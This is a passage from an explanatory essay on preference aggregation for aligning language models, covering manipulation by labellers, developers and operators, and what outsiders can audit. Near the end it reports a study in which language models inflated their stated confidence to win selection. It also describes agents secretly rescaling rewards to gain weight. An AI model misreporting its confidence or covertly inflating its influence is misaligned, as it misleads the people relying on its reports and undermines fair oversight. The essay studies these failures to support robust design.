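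Random selection has the most entries marked "holds", but it isn't necessarily the best rule. Unanimity in the table applies to individual responses. Random selection can violate the stronger version, which applies to whole policies, because a draw between two people's favourites can leave both worse off than a compromise would. The table also doesn't show how badly or how often a rule fails.

These properties depend on both the rule and the stage, and changing the rule can matter as much as changing the stage. The methods in the first two rows both combine preferences in the data, but only majority labels give Condorcet consistency. At the output stage, replacing ranked pairs with a count of first choices loses both Condorcet consistency and clone independence.

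The ideal conditions also fail in different places for different rules. Labels and summed rewards still have to pass through a fitted reward model, policy training or both. A maximal lottery depends on a learned preference model and the KL penalty, while an output vote depends on predicted votes and the generated candidates. To find out whether a guarantee has survived, a developer has to test the finished system. One way is to collect pairs of responses where every community prefers the same one, then check whether the system is more likely to write it.

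## Who can manipulate the result at each stage?

The properties above describe what a rule does with reported preferences, but people sometimes gain by misreporting them. In Conitzer and colleagues' earlier example, someone who rated a response 0 instead of 3 pulled the average towards their own view, but the median stayed at 6, the rating the other two people gave.

Conitzer and colleagues note that using the median rating gives annotators no reason to lie if their only goal is to bring the group's rating closer to their own. Someone who rates a response below the median can move the median only by reporting a number above it, which pushes the result further from their own view. But annotators may care more about which answer the system gives. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara rate X at 5, 3 and 8 and Y at 6, 4 and 2, and the system gives the response with the higher median. If everyone reports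 honestly, X wins by 5 to 4. Ann prefers Y, so she reports 0 for X, which lowers X's median to 3, and Y wins.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under any deterministic voting rule with three or more possible winners, except a dictatorship, a voter can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. A rule is harder to exploit when people don't know it or don't know how others will vote, but Conitzer and colleagues compare relying on this ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security.

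### Data: false labels, extra accounts and chosen comparisons

Pooled comparisons follow the Borda count, which is easy to exploit. In the earlier example where 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, B wins by 0.7 to 0.6. If slightly more than a fifth of the population, all from the majority, claim to prefer C to B, B's score drops below 0.6 and A wins. An and Du conclude that collecting preference data is a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules that work even when participants act in their own interest.

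Majority labels prevent this manipulation, because A already beats both rivals and no lie about B and C changes that. But a small group can change the result when a majority is narrow. In the three-community example, B beats C with 51.3% of the vote. If 1.3% of the population switched sides on that pair, the labels would form a cycle and all three responses would get the same reward. A system that had almost always answered B would then return to the reference policy's even mixture.

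A manipulator can also add labels. Conitzer and colleagues describe a property called false-name-proofness, which means that nobody benefits from taking part under several accounts. The median doesn't have this property. If the person who rates the response at 3 opens two more accounts and gives the same rating from each, the ratings become 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median falls from 6 to 3, even though every rating is honest.

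Whoever chooses the comparisons can change the result without falsifying any labels. In the earlier example, adding four rewordings of C to the pool makes A win instead of B. Individual annotators rarely have this power, but developers and data contractors do, and users have some of it when a company learns from their conversations.

Developers can discourage false labels where they can later check the answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers drivers who judge which of two traffic reports is right. Road sensors later reveal the truth, and the platform gives more weight to drivers who have been accurate. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is then each driver's best strategy, and that the platform's average loss compared with following the most accurate driver shrinks towards zero. This method doesn't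 help with disagreements about values, such as whether a chatbot should share a view on abortion, because no later measurement can show which answer is right.

### Reward: exaggerated preferences

Adding up reward functions lets people gain by exaggerating. In the three-community example, C wins with an average reward of 2.80. Members of community 1 can make A win instead, without reversing any preference, by answering comparisons as if their rewards were 3.2 times as large. They then choose A over B 96% of the time instead of 73%, and A over C almost always instead of 88% of the time, which raises A's average reward to 2.81.

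Rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 stops this but leaves other ways to cheat. After rescaling, A wins with an average of 0.525 to B's 0.494. But if community 2 claims a raw reward of 2 for B instead of 1, B's average rises to 0.538 and B beats A, the option community 2 likes least.

People can also gain by lying about things they don't care about. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers and two features, which could be brevity and warmth. Ann cares only about brevity and Bob only about warmth. One response scores ½ on both features, and another scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labellers answer truthfully, the first response wins, with a total reward of 1 against ¾. If Ann answers as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes brevity, the first response's total falls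 to ½ and the second wins. Ann's true reward then rises from ½ to ¾, while Bob's falls from ½ to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one method that maximises total reward, a single dishonest labeller can make the policy almost worthless to the group. In their example, the labeller does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. They also prove that labellers can sometimes gain by lying under the maximin method of Chakraborty and colleagues.

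### Paying for honesty

Park and colleagues consider labellers who each divide 100% among the responses, and propose charging them for the effect they have on others. In their example, one labeller gives the first of two responses 60% and everyone else gives it 20%. The rule for combining their answers takes the lowest share that anyone gives each response and rescales these shares to total 100%, so the first response gets one third. If the first labeller claims about 87% instead, the response gets the 60% that labeller wanted, however many people disagree.

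Under the proposed mechanism, the developer picks the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's reported opinions. Each person then pays the amount by which their taking part increased the others' total distance from the chosen result.

Squared distance makes the arithmetic easy, because the result is then the plain average. Suppose that Ann's true opinion is 0.6 and nine other people report 0.2:

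| Ann's report | Result | Ann's distance from the result | Charge | Ann's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.24 | 0.130 | 0.014 | 0.144 |
| 1 (exaggerated) | 0.28 | 0.102 | 0.058 | 0.160 |

Exaggerating brings the result closer to Ann's opinion, but the higher charge more than cancels the gain. The same is true of any other lie, because Ann's distance from the result plus her charge equals everybody's combined distance from the result, minus an amount she can't affect. If she reports honestly, the developer minimises that combined distance.

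The proof assumes that a known distance formula measures how unhappy each person is with the result, and that people trade this distance against the charge at a fixed rate. In practice, a rich person might pay to get their way. Someone must also be able to collect the charges. Park and colleagues suggest a government agency that taxes labellers, or an AI company that adjusts their pay.

The guarantee also covers only people acting alone. If two of the ten people hold Ann's opinion and both report it honestly, each has a total cost of 0.114. If both report 1 instead, that falls to 0.103, so they gain by colluding. This is a known weakness of the family of mechanisms that Park and colleagues build on.

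### What honesty costs in welfare

Without payments, guaranteeing honesty can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that never rewards lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of labellers. More data doesn't raise this limit. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that the rule must either follow one fixed labeller, whose favourite may be useless to everyone else, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be bad.

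Picking one person at random and using their favourite also makes honesty the best strategy, because a person's report matters only if the system picks them. The outcome can be just as bad, though. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite, which they value at 1, and they all value a shared compromise at 0.9 and everything else at 0. The random draw gives an average reward of 0.1, while the compromise would give 0.9.

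The bound describes a worst case, and a developer can do better by restricting the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate how much weight each labeller puts on each feature, then take the median weight for each feature. To allow for errors in the estimates, they choose the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. They assume the system can adjust each feature independently. With perfect estimates, the method then amounts to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. Each vote has only two options, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply and nobody gains by lying.

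With imperfect estimates, a labeller may still gain a little by lying, but the proven limit on that gain halves when each labeller makes four times as many comparisons. The comparisons must be informative about every policy that a lie could produce, not just the best one.

The assumption that features are independent seems unrealistic for language models, since a shorter answer usually has less detail. The welfare guarantee also needs the median weight to be close to the average. This condition fails when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority, and the sign estimator has the same problem. A method that stops people from exaggerating will often also ignore people who really feel strongly.

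### Policy: influence without numbers

At the policy stage, Kim and colleagues limit how much a group can gain by misreporting, rather than trying to remove every reason to lie. Under their proportional method, a group that makes up a share w of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2 by misreporting. For a group with 30% of the population, the limit is 65%. They prove that under either the Borda count or a maximal lottery, some groups smaller than the whole population can misreport to raise their favourite's probability to certainty, or arbitrarily close to it.

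The limit is loose, so actual gains may be much smaller. Kim and colleagues simulated manipulation on their film rankings and measured the average gain in probability for a group's favourite. It was 0.061 with reward maximisation, 0.012 with Nash learning and 0.0009 with their own method at a sharpness of 1.

In Vojnović's networks with an averaged reference, where several agents train by observing one another, a dishonest agent's power depends on its influence, or long-run share of attention, and not on how many others disagree with it. If many followers observe one central agent, and each gives it twice as much attention as the central agent gives all the followers combined, the central agent has two thirds of the influence whether it has ten followers or ten thousand.

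When all agents have equal β and judge responses against a fixed standard, the central agent can make everyone write X by preferring it to Y by slightly more than half a point, even if ten thousand followers all prefer Y by 1 point. An agent can also multiply its weight by rescaling its own reward model, which no other agent sees. If the agents instead judge responses against one another's current behaviour, rescaling has only a bounded effect, but an agent can still gain weight by secretly lowering its β.

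These results require influence to flow from every agent to every other, so they don't cover a chain of models where each one learns only from the model before it.

### Output: control of the agenda

When a system simulates a vote on each question, nobody votes at that moment, so nobody can cast a dishonest vote. People can still mislead the models that predict their votes by giving false answers when the developer collects the training data. The operator has more direct power, because in Conitzer and colleagues' proposal the live system generates both the candidate responses and the descriptions of the simulated voters.

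Social choice theorists use the term "agenda control" for control over the list of options. Ann, Bob and Cara's preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An operator can make A win by leaving out C, B win by leaving out A, or C win by leaving out B. The operator can therefore decide the result even when everyone votes honestly and the votes are counted correctly.

A Condorcet winner reduces this power but doesn't remove it. In the three-community example, B wins under ranked pairs whenever it is on the list, but if the operator leaves it out, A beats C by 65% to 35%. A weaker voting rule, such as counting only first choices, gives the operator more options. A would win that count with 40%, but if the operator added a second wording of A, its supporters could split 20% to 20%, and C would win with 35%.

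Letting each community's model propose candidates takes some control away from the operator, but the models may then compete to be chosen. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a design that selects among language models' answers by the confidence each model states. The researchers kept the answers and evidence fixed and changed only the announced payoffs. When the payoff depended only on being selected, stated confidence rose by 0.218 on average, and 95.8% of eligible models crossed the cut-off for selection. Adding a payoff for accurate confidence reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. The tasks didn't involve conflicting values, but the result suggests that a developer shouldn't let community models rate the importance of their own answers.

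### What outsiders can inspect

Manipulation is less worrying if outsiders can detect it. The comparison below is an inference from how the methods work, and it assumes that the developer publishes the relevant records:

| Stage | What outsiders could inspect | What they could check | What they still couldn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Labels and a record of who made them | Vote counts, duplicate accounts and which pairs people compared | Whether the labels are honest |
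| Reward | The welfare function and each community's reward model | The combined reward for any response | Whether a community exaggerated |
| Policy | The trained weights | How the system behaves on chosen prompts | Whose preferences caused that behaviour |
| Output | A log of candidates, predicted votes and winners | The result of each vote | Whether real people would have voted that way |

The welfare function is the easiest of these to read, but it reveals little on its own, because "Maximise the average reward" looks the same whether or not community 1 has multiplied its rewards by 3.2. Labels are harder to read but easier to recount. But to confirm that the developer trained on the published labels, outsiders may have to repeat the training, which few of them could afford.

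Trained weights are the least informative record, because a language model has billions of them and they don't list the preferences behind its behaviour. Vojnović's networks are a partial exception. Before training starts, an auditor who knows each agent's β and how much attention the agents give one another can calculate how much each agent will count in the collective decision, without seeing anyone's preferences.

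Outsiders can use a log of votes to recount a single decision, which no other stage allows. To detect agenda control, they would also need access to the model that generates the candidates, so they could rerun it and check whether answers the model often writes are missing from the log.

Publishing records can also make manipulation easier. If anyone can look up how a named annotator labelled each pair, someone who bribes annotators can check that they did as they were told. Secret ballots prevent this in elections. A developer could publish the labels without names and let an independent auditor check the identities in private.
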